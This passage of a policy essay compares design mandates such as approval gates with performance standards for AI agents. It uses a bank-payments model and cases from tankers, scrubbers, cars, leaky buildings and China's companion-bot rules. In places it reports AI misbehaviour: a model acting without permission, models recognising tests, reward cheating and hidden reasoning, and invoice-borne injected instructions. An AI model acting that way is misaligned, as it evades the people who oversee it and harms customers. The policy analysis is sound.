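Theorists disagree about which kind of standard is better when the firm knows more than the regulator. The usual view is that the firm's superior knowledge favours performance standards. Hueth and Melkonyan broadly agree, since in their model a design standard is efficient when the regulator knows nearly as much as the firm about the available technologies. *Regulation of Performance Standards versus Equipment Specification with Asymmetric Information* (Marino 1998) instead finds that, under conditions Marino considers reasonable, specifying the equipment is more efficient when the firm has more accurate knowledge of its safety technology than the regulator does. Developers'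 superior knowledge of AI systems is therefore not a decisive argument for either kind of standard.

### Penalties that are too small

The bank's decision depends on P as much as on inspection. If the bank has only $5 million to lose, a larger fine makes no difference. Even a 30 per cent chance of discovery then gives an expected cost of $1.7 million, which is less than k, so the bank cheats.

A low legal maximum on fines has the same effect. California can impose at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. Even if inspectors were certain to catch the bank, the expected cost of cheating with one such fine would be $1.2 million, too little to make the bank keep its clerks. The regulator would have to fine the bank for several violations at once, or order it to stop using the assistant, which would cost the bank much more.

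### Banks with different costs

Usually, some firms in an industry keep the bounded design and others drop it. Suppose 100 banks have the same g, e, q and P, but their values of k are spread evenly between zero and $5 million. Suppose also that k is proportional to the number of payments a bank handles, since each payment needs a check.

| Rule | Banks that keep the bounded design | Share of all payments they handle |
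|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | 20 | 4% |
| Design mandate, d = 30% | 64 | 41% |
| Design mandate, d = 10% | 24 | 6% |

The large banks drop the bounded design first because they save the most by doing so. Even under the stronger mandate, most payments would go out without a clerk's approval, so a regulator that judged the mandate by the number of compliant banks would be too optimistic. The regulator could correct this by inspecting large banks more often or by making the penalty rise with the number of payments.

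Differences in cost also make a uniform rule wasteful, because some banks could provide the same protection for much less than others. Li and Shi (2010) modelled a similar problem with factories that differ in productivity. They found that an emission standard serves society better than a tax only if those differences are small and the producers have strong market power. They did not study design mandates, but their result is a reason not to regulate a hundred banks as if they were identical.

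Letting firms trade is another remedy for unequal costs, but it would be a poor way to limit behaviour that nobody can count. Under trading, a bank that could prevent unauthorised payments cheaply would prevent more than the law required and sell the surplus to a bank that could not. Montero (2005), in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, found that ordinary standards can do better than trading when the regulator observes only each firm's technology, not its emissions.

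Firms may also differ in how competently they run their controls. Cho and Hooker (2006), in *Selection of Food Safety Standards*, simulated a food industry with efficient and inefficient firms. They found that process standards could be preferable to performance standards when most firms were inefficient and varied widely in the effort they put into safety. This result is a reason to give more detailed instructions to the many ordinary businesses that run AI assistants than to the few companies that train the models.

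The model also treats the number of payments as fixed, whereas a rule can change how much firms produce and what they charge. David Besanko's *Performance versus Design Standards in the Regulation of Pollution* (1987) compared the two kinds of rule in an industry with only a few firms and found that a design standard can be better. Marino (1995), in *Are safety and environmental performance standards optimal regulatory instruments?*, showed that performance standards are generally not optimal if competition is imperfect and spending on safety affects the cost of producing one more unit. An approval gate meets the second condition, because every extra payment takes another 30 seconds of a clerk's time. But Marino's result does not show that design mandates are better, so a legislature would still have to compare how the two kinds of rule affect prices and safety in the market it wants to regulate.

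### Making the bounded design cheaper

So far k has been fixed, but engineers can reduce it. Suppose a software company invents a screen that shows each draft beside the customer's message, so clerks can check it faster without missing more mistakes. This cuts k from $2 million to $1.2 million. Under the stronger mandate, the bank keeps its clerks anyway, so it saves $0.8 million a year and would pay the inventor almost that much. Under the performance standard, it has already dismissed its clerks. Going back to the bounded design would cost $1.2 million to avoid an expected cost of $1.0 million, so the invention is worth nothing to the bank.

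Under the performance standard, a better invention that reduced k to $0.7 million would bring the clerks back, but it would be worth only $0.3 million a year to the bank, compared with $1.3 million under the mandate. The mandate therefore gives inventors a much stronger reason to make approval gates cheaper, if inspectors enforce it. It gives them little reason to look for a safe alternative to the gate, because the bank could not legally use one.

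Requate (2005), in *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, surveys research on how regulation affects the development and use of cleaner technology. It mainly concludes that in competitive markets, taxes and tradable permits usually do better than fixed rules. Fullerton counts both performance standards and design standards as fixed rules, so the survey doesn't support one over the other. Its findings suggest instead charging the bank for each unauthorised payment. The bank would then gain from any invention that prevented such payments, even after it had met the legal standard. But a charge, like a performance standard, works only if the regulator can count the violations.

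### Rivals at home and abroad

The largest part of k in the example is the $1.7 million of business that the bank loses to faster rivals. If every bank had to keep its clerks, none would lose customers this way. Each would pay $1.2 million in wages and avoid $0.9 million in losses from mistakes, so the bound would cost it only $0.3 million a year. Customers would still have to wait for their payments, which the banks' accounts would not reflect.

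Each bank would still be tempted to cheat. If it were the only one to offer instant payment, it might gain as much business as it would otherwise have lost, so k would still be $2 million. The banks might therefore support a mandate that inspectors enforced against all of them, but evade one that inspectors enforced badly. For the same reason, a firm may sincerely say it would keep a bounded design if its competitors did, yet drop the design when it suspects that one of them has done so.

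Foreign rivals make this harder. If the law binds only domestic banks, customers can take the same $1.7 million of business abroad. A legislature can prevent some of this by applying the rule to anyone who sends money through the domestic payment network, wherever the assistant runs. A law against training long-term planners has no similar point of control, because a company could train the model in another country and sell access to it over the internet, unless governments also controlled the computing power it needed.

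Environmental economists call a country that attracts dirty industry with weak rules a pollution haven. A stricter country loses business to the haven but keeps its own air clean, unless the pollutant is one like carbon dioxide that does damage everywhere. A misdirected payment is closer to local pollution. A country that requires approval of payments protects its own customers whatever other countries do, so it could sensibly adopt that rule by itself. An AI system that escapes human control is closer to carbon dioxide, so a ban on dangerous planners depends much more on agreement with other governments.

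Competition between countries could also favour strict rules. According to the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, strict environmental rules can push domestic firms to innovate and so become more competitive. A country that required approval gates early might later have the companies that make the best ones. But this would help its exports only if foreign customers wanted gates, or if their governments later required them.

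### How fast the cost gap is growing

More capable models raise k even if wages stay the same. The clerks save the bank $0.9 million a year only because the assistant makes so many mistakes. If a new model makes one mistake in 100,000 instructions, the saving falls below $20,000 and k rises to $2.9 million. Faster rivals and a larger volume of payments raise k further. The table adds these changes one at a time and shows how likely discovery must be in any year for the bank to keep the bounded design.

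| Change | k ($ million) | Performance standard: q must exceed | Design mandate: d must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.0 | 15% | 18% |
| The model errs once in 100,000 instructions | 2.9 | 24% | 27% |
| Lost business also rises by half | 3.7 | 32% | 35% |
| The bank's payments and lost business then double | 7.5 | 70% | 73% |

Under a mandate with a 30 per cent chance of discovering a violation, the bank would keep the clerks after the first improvement but not after the second change. To prevent the bank from dropping the gate then, the regulator could inspect more often, or the legislature could set the penalty at five times the bank's yearly saving from dropping it. With that penalty, a 20 per cent chance of discovery would be enough however large k became, as long as the bank could afford to pay.

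The growth of k is not always a reason to strengthen the rule. If the legislature required clerks only to prevent mistakes, most of the need for them disappears once a model rarely makes any. But a falling rate of ordinary mistakes is little evidence of whether a system would exceed its authority when it mattered most. A mandate meant to prevent that becomes harder to enforce as models improve, even if the danger has not changed.

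The best available evidence on the direction of k comes from people who use coding agents. Many Claude Code users turn off its permission requests, and experienced users are more likely than new ones to let it run without approval. These users evidently think the protection is not worth the interruptions. But Anthropic's figures compare people with different amounts of experience rather than following the same people through successive models, so they do not give a rate of growth. People who disliked interruptions may also have been more likely to keep using the product. Coding mistakes are also often easier to undo than payments.

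Speed probably raises k as well. If an agent takes 20 minutes to do a job and then waits ten minutes for approval, the wait adds 50% to the total time. If its successor does the job in two minutes, the same wait is five times as long as the work. The delay also depends heavily on where a law puts the gate. An agent that needs 40 approvals during a job, each with a ten-minute wait, spends more than six and a half hours waiting. An agent that needs one approval before the final step waits only ten minutes, although the person may need longer to check a larger piece of work.

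So k is probably rising for systems that need approval at every step, and may be rising much more slowly for those that need it only before a consequential action. Neither the coding data nor the invented figures for the bank are enough to put a dollar value on the change. Researchers could get one by offering similar firms both versions of the same assistant and randomly varying the discount on the bounded version. The discount at which half the firms chose the bounded version would estimate the typical k, provided the firms that chose it had to keep the gate switched on. Repeating the trial with each new model, on the same tasks, would show how fast k was growing.

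They should also record how many hours people spent checking, how long actions waited, what the prevented mistakes would have cost, and how many customers left for a faster rival. These figures would show whether cheaper checking could close the gap or whether competition caused most of it. Asking firms what the bounded design costs them would be easier but less reliable, because a firm that hopes to avoid a mandate has a reason to exaggerate.

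## What happened when other industries had to adopt a costlier safe design

Governments have already made several industries pay for safer designs. People studied the best-documented cases, such as oil tankers and rotting houses, because something went unusually right or wrong. These cases can therefore show how a rule works or fails, but not how often it does either.

Direct comparisons between kinds of rule are also rare. When Popp wrote *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001), he knew of no earlier empirical study comparing innovation under prescriptive rules with innovation under a market in pollution permits. At the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarise, several participants thought performance standards were probably preferable in the vast majority of situations, but recognised that they had little evidence for this.

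### Double-hulled tankers

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which set liability rules and also mandated a safer tanker design. New tankers in US waters must have two hulls, one inside the other, so that a rock can tear the outer hull without reaching the oil. Owners had to retire single-hulled tankers over 25 years.

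The Norwegian ship inspection company DNV estimated that double sides and a double bottom would add 8 to 15 per cent to fabrication costs, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *VERITAS CITES VALUE OF DOUBLE SIDES, BOTTOMS*. That came to $3.4 million for a ship that can carry 135,000 tons and $8.7 million for one that can carry 250,000.

Owners could not easily avoid this cost. An inspector can climb into the space between the hulls, and a convincing fake would cost about as much as a real second hull. In terms of the bank's calculation, e alone is about as large as k, so even a small chance of a penalty makes cheating unprofitable. Foreign shipowners also had to comply to deliver oil to American ports.

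Researchers who analysed vessel accidents that the US Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008 found that a double hull reduced the average size of a spill by 62 per cent for tanker ships and 20 per cent for tank barges. But the mandate does not account for the whole decline in oil spills. PWSRCAC's *Double hull tanker review*, from a citizens' council in Alaska, notes that spillage from tankers was already falling and that a second hull makes a spill smaller but does not prevent the accident. The National Academies attributed the drop in American spills between 1991 and 1995 to several changes, including greater awareness among shipowners.

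Later research largely supported Congress's choice of design. A National Academies study compared 17 tanker designs and found that none was best in every accident but that the double hull was among the best value for money, as Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* reported. But the term "double hull" covers ships that are not equally safe. Some have no lengthwise wall dividing their cargo tanks, and the National Academies found that these protect less well in some accidents. A law that simply required an "approval gate" would have the same weakness, because a gate could comply even if it showed the clerk only an amount and not the customer's message.

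The comparison with AI has a limit. A second hull works whether or not the crew pays attention, and the hazard it guards against does not adapt to it. A tool-only system shares only the first of these advantages. Its missing credential protects the bank even when nobody is watching, whereas an approval gate works only if a clerk reads the requests.

### Scrubbers at coal plants

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, from a power plant's exhaust. In 1977 Congress required most new coal plants to remove 90 per cent of this gas, and those with very low emissions to remove 70 per cent. Burning cleaner coal was not enough to comply, so most new plants needed a scrubber, even though the requirement looked like a performance standard. According to Popp, Congress did this deliberately to protect the jobs of miners who dug high-sulphur coal.

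Scrubbers spread to new plants, but their owners did little more than the law required. Of the scrubbers that came under the 1977 rule, 44 per cent removed exactly 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide and only 17 per cent removed more. Sixteen scrubbers removed less than 90 per cent, but 14 of these qualified for the lower requirement.

In 1990 Congress replaced the requirement with a market in emissions permits. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and a plant that cut its emissions cheaply could sell spare permits. Popp cites an estimate that scrubbers produced only 45 per cent of that year's reductions, while the rest came from switching fuels, for example to low-sulphur coal. This suggests that a scrubber was often not the cheapest way to cut emissions, especially after railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport.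 It does not mean that any plant scrapped a scrubber, since these were presumably older plants that had never needed one.

Popp studied scrubber patents and found that those from before 1990 lowered the cost of running a scrubber but had almost no effect on how much sulphur dioxide it removed. In the 1990s, new patents improved removal as well, and Popp estimates that each year's patents raised it by about 1.6 per cent. Raising removal from 90 to 95 per cent halves the sulphur dioxide emitted, and 73 per cent of the scrubbers that came into use under the new regime removed at least 95 per cent.

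This fits the incentives in the bank example. A firm that must use an approval gate will pay for a cheaper gate, but not for one that catches more mistakes than the law requires. Popp's results do not show that the market produced more inventions overall. The number of scrubber patents peaked before trading began and did not recover, perhaps because permits sold for far less than predicted. Patents also vary greatly in value, so his estimates describe only the average patent.

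The 1977 rule covered only new plants, because Congress worried about the cost of refitting old ones. An owner could avoid it by running an old plant for longer. Exempting existing systems would matter less for AI, because developers replace their models often, but only if a firm could not describe each new model as an update of an exempt one. The market would be harder to copy, because no instrument measures an AI system's tendency to exceed its authority the way one measures sulphur dioxide in a chimney.

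### Catalytic converters

American exhaust limits show how a performance standard can spread one design across an industry. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from new cars by about 90 per cent within a few years. The law did not require a particular device, but most carmakers fitted catalytic converters to their 1975 models.

The catalytic converter costs the buyer money, but the buyer gets little of the benefit because everyone breathes the same air. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the government also had to make sure that petrol stations sold unleaded fuel. Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency postponed the full limits several times because carmakers said they could not meet them. A legislature that sets a standard beyond current technology has to decide whether to believe such claims from firms that know more than it does.

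The standard worked as well as it did because it set limits on the pollution itself. Officials could test the exhaust of any car, and cars that met the full limits emitted roughly a tenth as much of these pollutants as earlier cars. The test was the weak point, and diesel manufacturers later used software to cheat it.

Petrol cars still have catalytic converters half a century later, but the law has never required one in a car that can meet the emissions limit without it. An electric car meets the limit because it has no exhaust. If Congress had required a converter in every car, it would have had to amend the law before anyone could sell an electric one. A rule that no payment may be sent without a clerk's decision lacks the flexibility of an emissions limit, because no future invention could comply without a clerk.

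### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act 1991, by contrast, replaced detailed instructions on how to build with a performance-based code, which came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government hoped to improve the economy by making it easier for builders to innovate and work efficiently.

From the mid-1990s, builders in New Zealand put up thousands of buildings that leaked. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate by the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that put the resulting liability at NZ$11.3 billion. A higher estimate of NZ$33 billion is based on the assumption that 110,000 homes would each cost NZ$300,000 to repair or replace.

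People still disagree about why the houses leaked. According to the account cited by The Regulatory Review, the code did not require buildings to keep out rain. But *Weathertight homes*, a case study by New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), says the leaking houses did not comply with the code, and blames a combination of changes, including the move to performance-based rules. If the ministry is right, the problem was more that officials approved houses that did not meet the code than that the code lacked a requirement. Two parliamentary inquiries and an independent review also blamed inadequate inspection, according to Good Returns' *Govt announces building law changes* (2003). Zuccollo and Hensen question whether the performance-based law was at fault.

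Inspectors cannot see whether water is getting into a wall once the cladding is on, and the timber may take years to rot. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that local authorities applied the code separately and had weak ways of passing on what they learned. It argues that insurers and the courts were poorly placed to identify and price the main causes of the leaks, so liability did not make up for weak inspection.

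In 2003 the government proposed reforms that it expected to add about 3 per cent to the cost of a new house. Assuming a house costs as much to repair or replace as to build, the reforms would pay for themselves if they saved more than three houses in every hundred.

A performance standard for AI agents could fail in the same way if a system passed its approval test and its faults appeared only after thousands of firms had installed it. Unlike builders, developers can replace a faulty model everywhere within days. But its faults could be harder to find than rot in a wall, because a model might recognise tests and behave differently during them.

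### China's rules on AI companions

The most recent case, and the closest to AI regulation, is China's first set of rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), the rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", such as a virtual girlfriend, and exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research. Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and intervene when a user is in severe distress. They may not offer virtual partners to minors.

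The rules therefore prescribe some features of a safer companion but do not ban companions for adults. Even so, ByteDance and Alibaba announced on 3 July that their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, would stop offering custom agents, which are characters that users design and talk to. Tencent had already removed a similar feature, and NetEase was closing its companion app Miaoshi, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI ‘girlfriends’, virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China*.

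The companies mostly moved the product instead of redesigning it. 吕 (2026) reported in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* that people could still create human-like characters in two other products, the companion app Maoxiang and the agent-building platform Coze. The government had not yet published detailed standards, so the companies could not be sure which designs would comply.

Complying within a general chatbot would also have been expensive. Users can coax even a work assistant into playing a companion, so ByteDance would have had to monitor millions of characters. Putting companions in a separate app limits the duties to that app. Huxiu's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026) describes withdrawing companions from the main chatbot as the cheapest way to avoid the risk.

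The rules may not have been the only reason for the shutdowns. Companion chats can run to a hundred or more turns, compared with three to five for an ordinary question, and Doubao offered them free, according to TMTPost's *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周，哪些小厂在“商战”中喝汤？*. Maoxiang can recover some of the computing cost of these chats by selling extras. An analyst quoted in Ma and Zhang's *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026) suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on features with limited commercial prospects.

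Both chatbots removed the feature on 15 July. Qwen closed it at once, while Doubao gave users until 15 October to move their characters to Maoxiang, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). The characters' memories of past conversations did not move with them. One woman had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character based on her former boyfriend. She moved her data to Maoxiang and also paid for a replacement on another platform, but told Sixth Tone that it never felt the same.

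Other users left negative reviews or uninstalled the apps in protest. Smaller rivals such as Xingye tried to attract them with "one-click move" tools. Mint's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* quotes the law professor Angela Zhang, who doubts the rules will hold back companion services much, because companies are working on alternatives.

It is too early to know whether the rules reduced emotional dependence, which is much harder to measure than spilled oil. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20 per cent said they wanted to talk only to AI. Repeating the survey would give one rough measure.

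The rules concern emotional attachment, not autonomy, so they are weak evidence of whether approval gates would work. They do suggest that a firm can drop the regulated product or move it to wherever compliance is cheapest, a choice the bank's calculation left out. A law requiring approval gates might similarly lead large developers to remove agents from their general chatbots, leaving customers to get agents from specialist companies. The outcome would be worse if those companies were harder to supervise.

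### The four conditions

Four conditions help explain why these rules had such different results: whether a safe design already existed, whether inspectors could see if a firm used it, whether anyone could measure the harm, and whether the rule bound all competitors. The table also applies these conditions to AI.

| Case | Safe design already existed | Inspectors could see it | Harm was measurable | All competitors were bound |
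|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double hulls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes in US waters, after a long transition |
| Scrubbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, old plants were exempt |
| Catalytic converters | Only just | Yes, and they could test the exhaust | Yes | Yes, for new cars |
| Leaky buildings | Yes, but builders were free to depart from it | Only before the walls were closed | Yes, but years later | Yes |
| China's AI companions | In part | In part | Poorly | Yes, within China |
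| Tool-only AI today | Yes, for work that ends in an answer or draft | Yes, with access to credentials and connections | Depends on the harm | No |
| Approval-gated AI today | The gate exists, but its reliability is doubtful | The gate, but not the clerk's attention | Depends on the harm | No |

Double hulls met all four conditions and are the clearest success. Scrubbers met three, and the exemption for old plants let much of the industry avoid the cost. New Zealand's rules applied to every builder, but that did not help much when inspectors could not see the fault in time. Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and other differences between the industries may explain part of the pattern.

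Coglianese and colleagues report that some participants in a workshop thought design standards might be preferable when the risk is high and "existing technologies are known to work well". Tool-only AI meets this test for some jobs. Developers know how to build an assistant that drafts payments but cannot send them, and an inspector can check its credentials and connections. No tool-only design exists for work that consists of taking actions, such as running a software system overnight. A customer can also turn a tool-only product into an agent by adding a loop, which costs less than altering a tanker's design.

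Approval gates are just as available, but there is much less evidence that they work. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so someone would have to measure how well bank clerks do before claiming the design works for payments.

The ability to measure the harm depends more on which harm the legislature fears than on the design. Auditors can count unauthorised payments, much as the Coast Guard can estimate how much oil a ship has spilled, but a regulator can only predict the risk that an AI will escape human control.

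No law yet binds all competitors to either design. The EU's oversight duties do not yet apply, and the Financial Stability Board's guidance is voluntary. Of the four conditions, a law that binds all competitors is the easiest for a legislature to create, at least where it controls access to something they need, such as a port. The United States was able to require double hulls on tankers that unloaded oil at its ports. A domestic payment network could give a legislature similar control over AI-initiated payments.

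## Combining a required design with a way out by proof

When Congress required double hulls on tankers, it made no exception for other designs that would protect the sea equally well. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, also requires double hulls on large new tankers, but it accepts a different design if the designer shows that the ship would protect against spills at least as well. A law on AI could follow this pattern by requiring a clerk to approve each payment, but letting a bank do without the clerks if it proved that another arrangement was equally safe.

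### How an equivalence clause works

Some participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarise recommended such equivalence clauses as one way to reduce the weaknesses of both design mandates and performance standards. A small bank that cannot afford a proof can hire a clerk and know that it complies, and a large bank that finds a better design has a legal way to use it.

An equivalence clause puts the burden of proof on the firm, whereas a regulator enforcing an ordinary performance standard usually has to show that a firm broke the limit. The bank has to make its case before it changes anything, and the clerks stay if the evidence is inconclusive. They should also stay if the regulator is slow to decide. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline.

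To get IMO approval for a new tanker design, the designer has to estimate how much oil it would spill in a wide range of collisions and groundings, and compare that with the estimate for a double-hulled ship. In 1997 the IMO approved the Coulombi Egg, a design that uses the pressure of the sea to limit how much oil escapes from a torn tank. The United States still insisted on double hulls, and shipowners do not appear to have built any tankers to the new design. A bank that operates in several countries would have the same problem if only one of them accepted its proof.

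The bank also has to know how safe the required design is. Participants in the workshop warned that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf", because perhaps nobody has measured how well it works. Suppose, as before, that the assistant misreads five of the bank's 10,000 daily instructions. The last column of the table shows how many instructions an autonomous version would have to handle without a mistake to prove, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is as safe as the clerks.

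| Share of wrong drafts the clerks catch | Wrong payments that get through | Error rate to match | Instructions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, as in Anthropic's study | 4.3 a day | 1 in 2,300 | 7,000 |
| 90% | 1 every two days | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 98% | 1 every ten days | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

An exemption is therefore easiest to get where the gate works worst, and a bank could lower the standard it must meet by hurrying its clerks. The legislature can prevent this by writing the benchmark into the law. The US rule for passenger trains similarly prescribes a design in which parts of each carriage absorb the impact of a crash, and states how much they must absorb in tests. Independent auditors would have to count the assistant's mistakes, because clerks who usually miss errors would miss them during the trial too.

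The regulator needs to be more certain when the stakes are higher. In the earlier example, the clerks were worth keeping if the chance that the assistant was unsafe exceeded 5 per cent. If an unsafe assistant could do $30 billion of harm instead of $30 million, that threshold would fall to 0.005 per cent, and no existing test could show that the risk was below it.

### What a safety case contains

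The usual form for such a proof is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The bank's case might start with the claim that its assistant will send no more than one wrong payment in 100,000. The bank would divide this into smaller claims, give evidence for each, and explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one. A critic can then challenge any step, which is harder to do with test results alone. The case would cover only this bank's payments, so the bank would need a new one before it let the assistant trade shares.

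*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases for companies that develop the most capable models, not for firms that build products on them. A bank that buys a model would need evidence from the model's developer as well as its own.

OpenAI took up the idea after the incidents of the summer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The technical part should cover three things:

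- Alignment training. Developers should find and repair flawed training tasks so that a model does not earn reward by cheating, and track whether it recognises tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that programs grading the model should not see its chain of thought, so that it does not learn to hide its reasoning.
- Containment. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sealed test environments to find the gaps, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.
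- Monitoring. A live system should catch known kinds of misbehaviour and pause the run automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

The guidelines also cover who judges the case. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond, as 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The reviewers include a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the case. If somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause all affected runs. After a serious incident, it should look for the cause in training and publish its findings.

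These guidelines do not cover how staff or customers use the finished model, so they would supply only the developer's part of the bank's case. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, whereas an equivalence clause would give the veto to a regulator. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. A bank should do the same, because a payment attempt that its software blocked is evidence of what the assistant would do without the block.

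### Whether the payments assistant could lose its gate

To remove the approval gate from every payment, the bank would have to support at least five claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely misreads an instruction | 300,000 real instructions without a mistake, checked by auditors | A bank could collect this in a month, with its clerks still in place |
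| It does not exceed its authority | Varied secret tests, and a record of every attempt in use | Weak: GPT-6 Astra failed some of OpenAI's tests even with a confirmation policy |
| Fraudsters cannot make it pay them | Attacks by independent testers, for example with instructions hidden in invoices | Testers can find holes but cannot prove that none remain |
| Training did not encourage it to get round controls | The developer's training records, checked by outsiders | Outside assessors are only beginning this work at OpenAI |
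| The bank would notice a failure in time | Drills with planted payments, and proof that the bank can recover the money | A bank could test this now |

The assessors at OpenAI offer a model for the second and fourth claims. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research will look for attempts at subversion in both tests and internal use, and will state which questions it could not assess. A bank's safety case should also list the questions it leaves unanswered.

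Fraud needs a separate row because official definitions may leave it out. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices that list unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the term covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. A payment caused by a fraudster's hidden instruction therefore falls outside the definition, even though the customer still loses the money.

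Present evidence could not support removing the gate altogether. OpenAI's safety chief told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra, the model the company shelved, would push ahead on a task without asking the user for permission, which a clerk's approval is meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had already reported that limited internal use of another model revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that during research the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it restricts what models can access and trains its frontier models without live internet access. The company relies more on alignment once a model is in wider use, but a bank has less evidence than the developer does for trusting the model.

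A narrower case could succeed now. Suppose the bank gives the assistant a credential that can pay only people the customer has paid before, up to $200 at a time and $20,000 a day in total. Even a malicious assistant could misdirect at most $20,000 a day with it, and only to payees the customers already knew. The bank would have to prove that the limits work and that the assistant cannot reach another credential, but it would not have to prove anything about the assistant's goals.

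### Requiring a reason for rejecting the safer design

A legislature could instead require a firm only to examine safer designs and explain why it rejected them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2024 chemical-accident rule similarly requires refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyse safer technologies, such as replacing a toxic ingredient with a less dangerous one. Some plants, including those that have had a recent accident, must also adopt at least one practicable safeguard. Companies originally had until May 2027 to comply with this part, but the agency announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and the future of the duty to adopt a safeguard was uncertain in 2026.

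A similar rule for AI would require the bank to compare the autonomous assistant with the bounded one in writing. The regulator would only have to judge whether the comparison was honest, not which assistant was safer. But a bank that saves $2 million a year by dismissing its clerks could cite the cost of the bounded assistant and keep the autonomous one. The written comparison might matter more in court, where an injured customer could use it to show that the bank knew of a workable safer design, so the bank's lawyers would want it to reveal as little as possible.

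### Tightening the bound as the stakes rise

An equivalence clause can require different levels of proof for different actions. Some proposals already tie safeguards to how dangerous a model is. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs.

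OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would set these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also does not depend on whether a model holds a payment credential, so a rule about bounded systems would do better to set its tiers by what each action could do:

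| Payment | Required by default | What proof could change |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $200, to someone the customer has paid before | One clerk approves | No clerk, if the credential enforces the limits |
| Any other payment up to $50,000 | One clerk approves | No clerk, if the bank has a full safety case |
| More than $50,000 | Two people approve separately | One person instead of two, but never none |

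The law would need to limit totals as well as single payments. Otherwise an assistant could avoid the top tier by splitting a payment of $60,000 into 300 payments of $200.

### Reviewing the default and the exemptions

A proof can become outdated. The workshop participants gave the example of a building whose fire protection no longer suits it after the owner puts it to a new use. A bank's exemption should therefore name the model, scaffold, permissions and kinds of customer it covers. It should lapse after a year, or sooner if the bank makes a significant change. Since developers replace models every few months, the regulator could accept a shorter set of tests for a minor update and require a full case for a new model.

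The required design also needs regular review. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing its risks. A regulator might review the default every year and publish its reasons for keeping or changing it. But the default should not expire automatically, because firms that disliked it could then get rid of it by delaying the review. If most banks had earned the same exemption, the regulator could make their design a second lawful default, so the remaining banks could use it without repeating the proof.

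### Whether regulators would grant exemptions too easily

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects safety cases to fail under commercial pressure. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, might favour some companies over others, and would end up approving dangerous projects. Westover is criticising plans in which a developer may proceed unless auditors find its argument unconvincing. Under an equivalence clause, a bank whose argument is unconvincing keeps its clerks and can continue operating while it looks for better evidence, which reduces the pressure on the regulator to approve.

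It does not remove the pressure, particularly after the first rival obtains an exemption. The regulator should publish every decision, including refusals, and start each exemption with a small share of payments. If it allowed 2 per cent at first, a mistaken approval would affect 200 payments a day instead of 10,000. Auditors could then compare the exempt payments with those the clerks still check, and the exemption would end automatically if the exempt payments had worse results.

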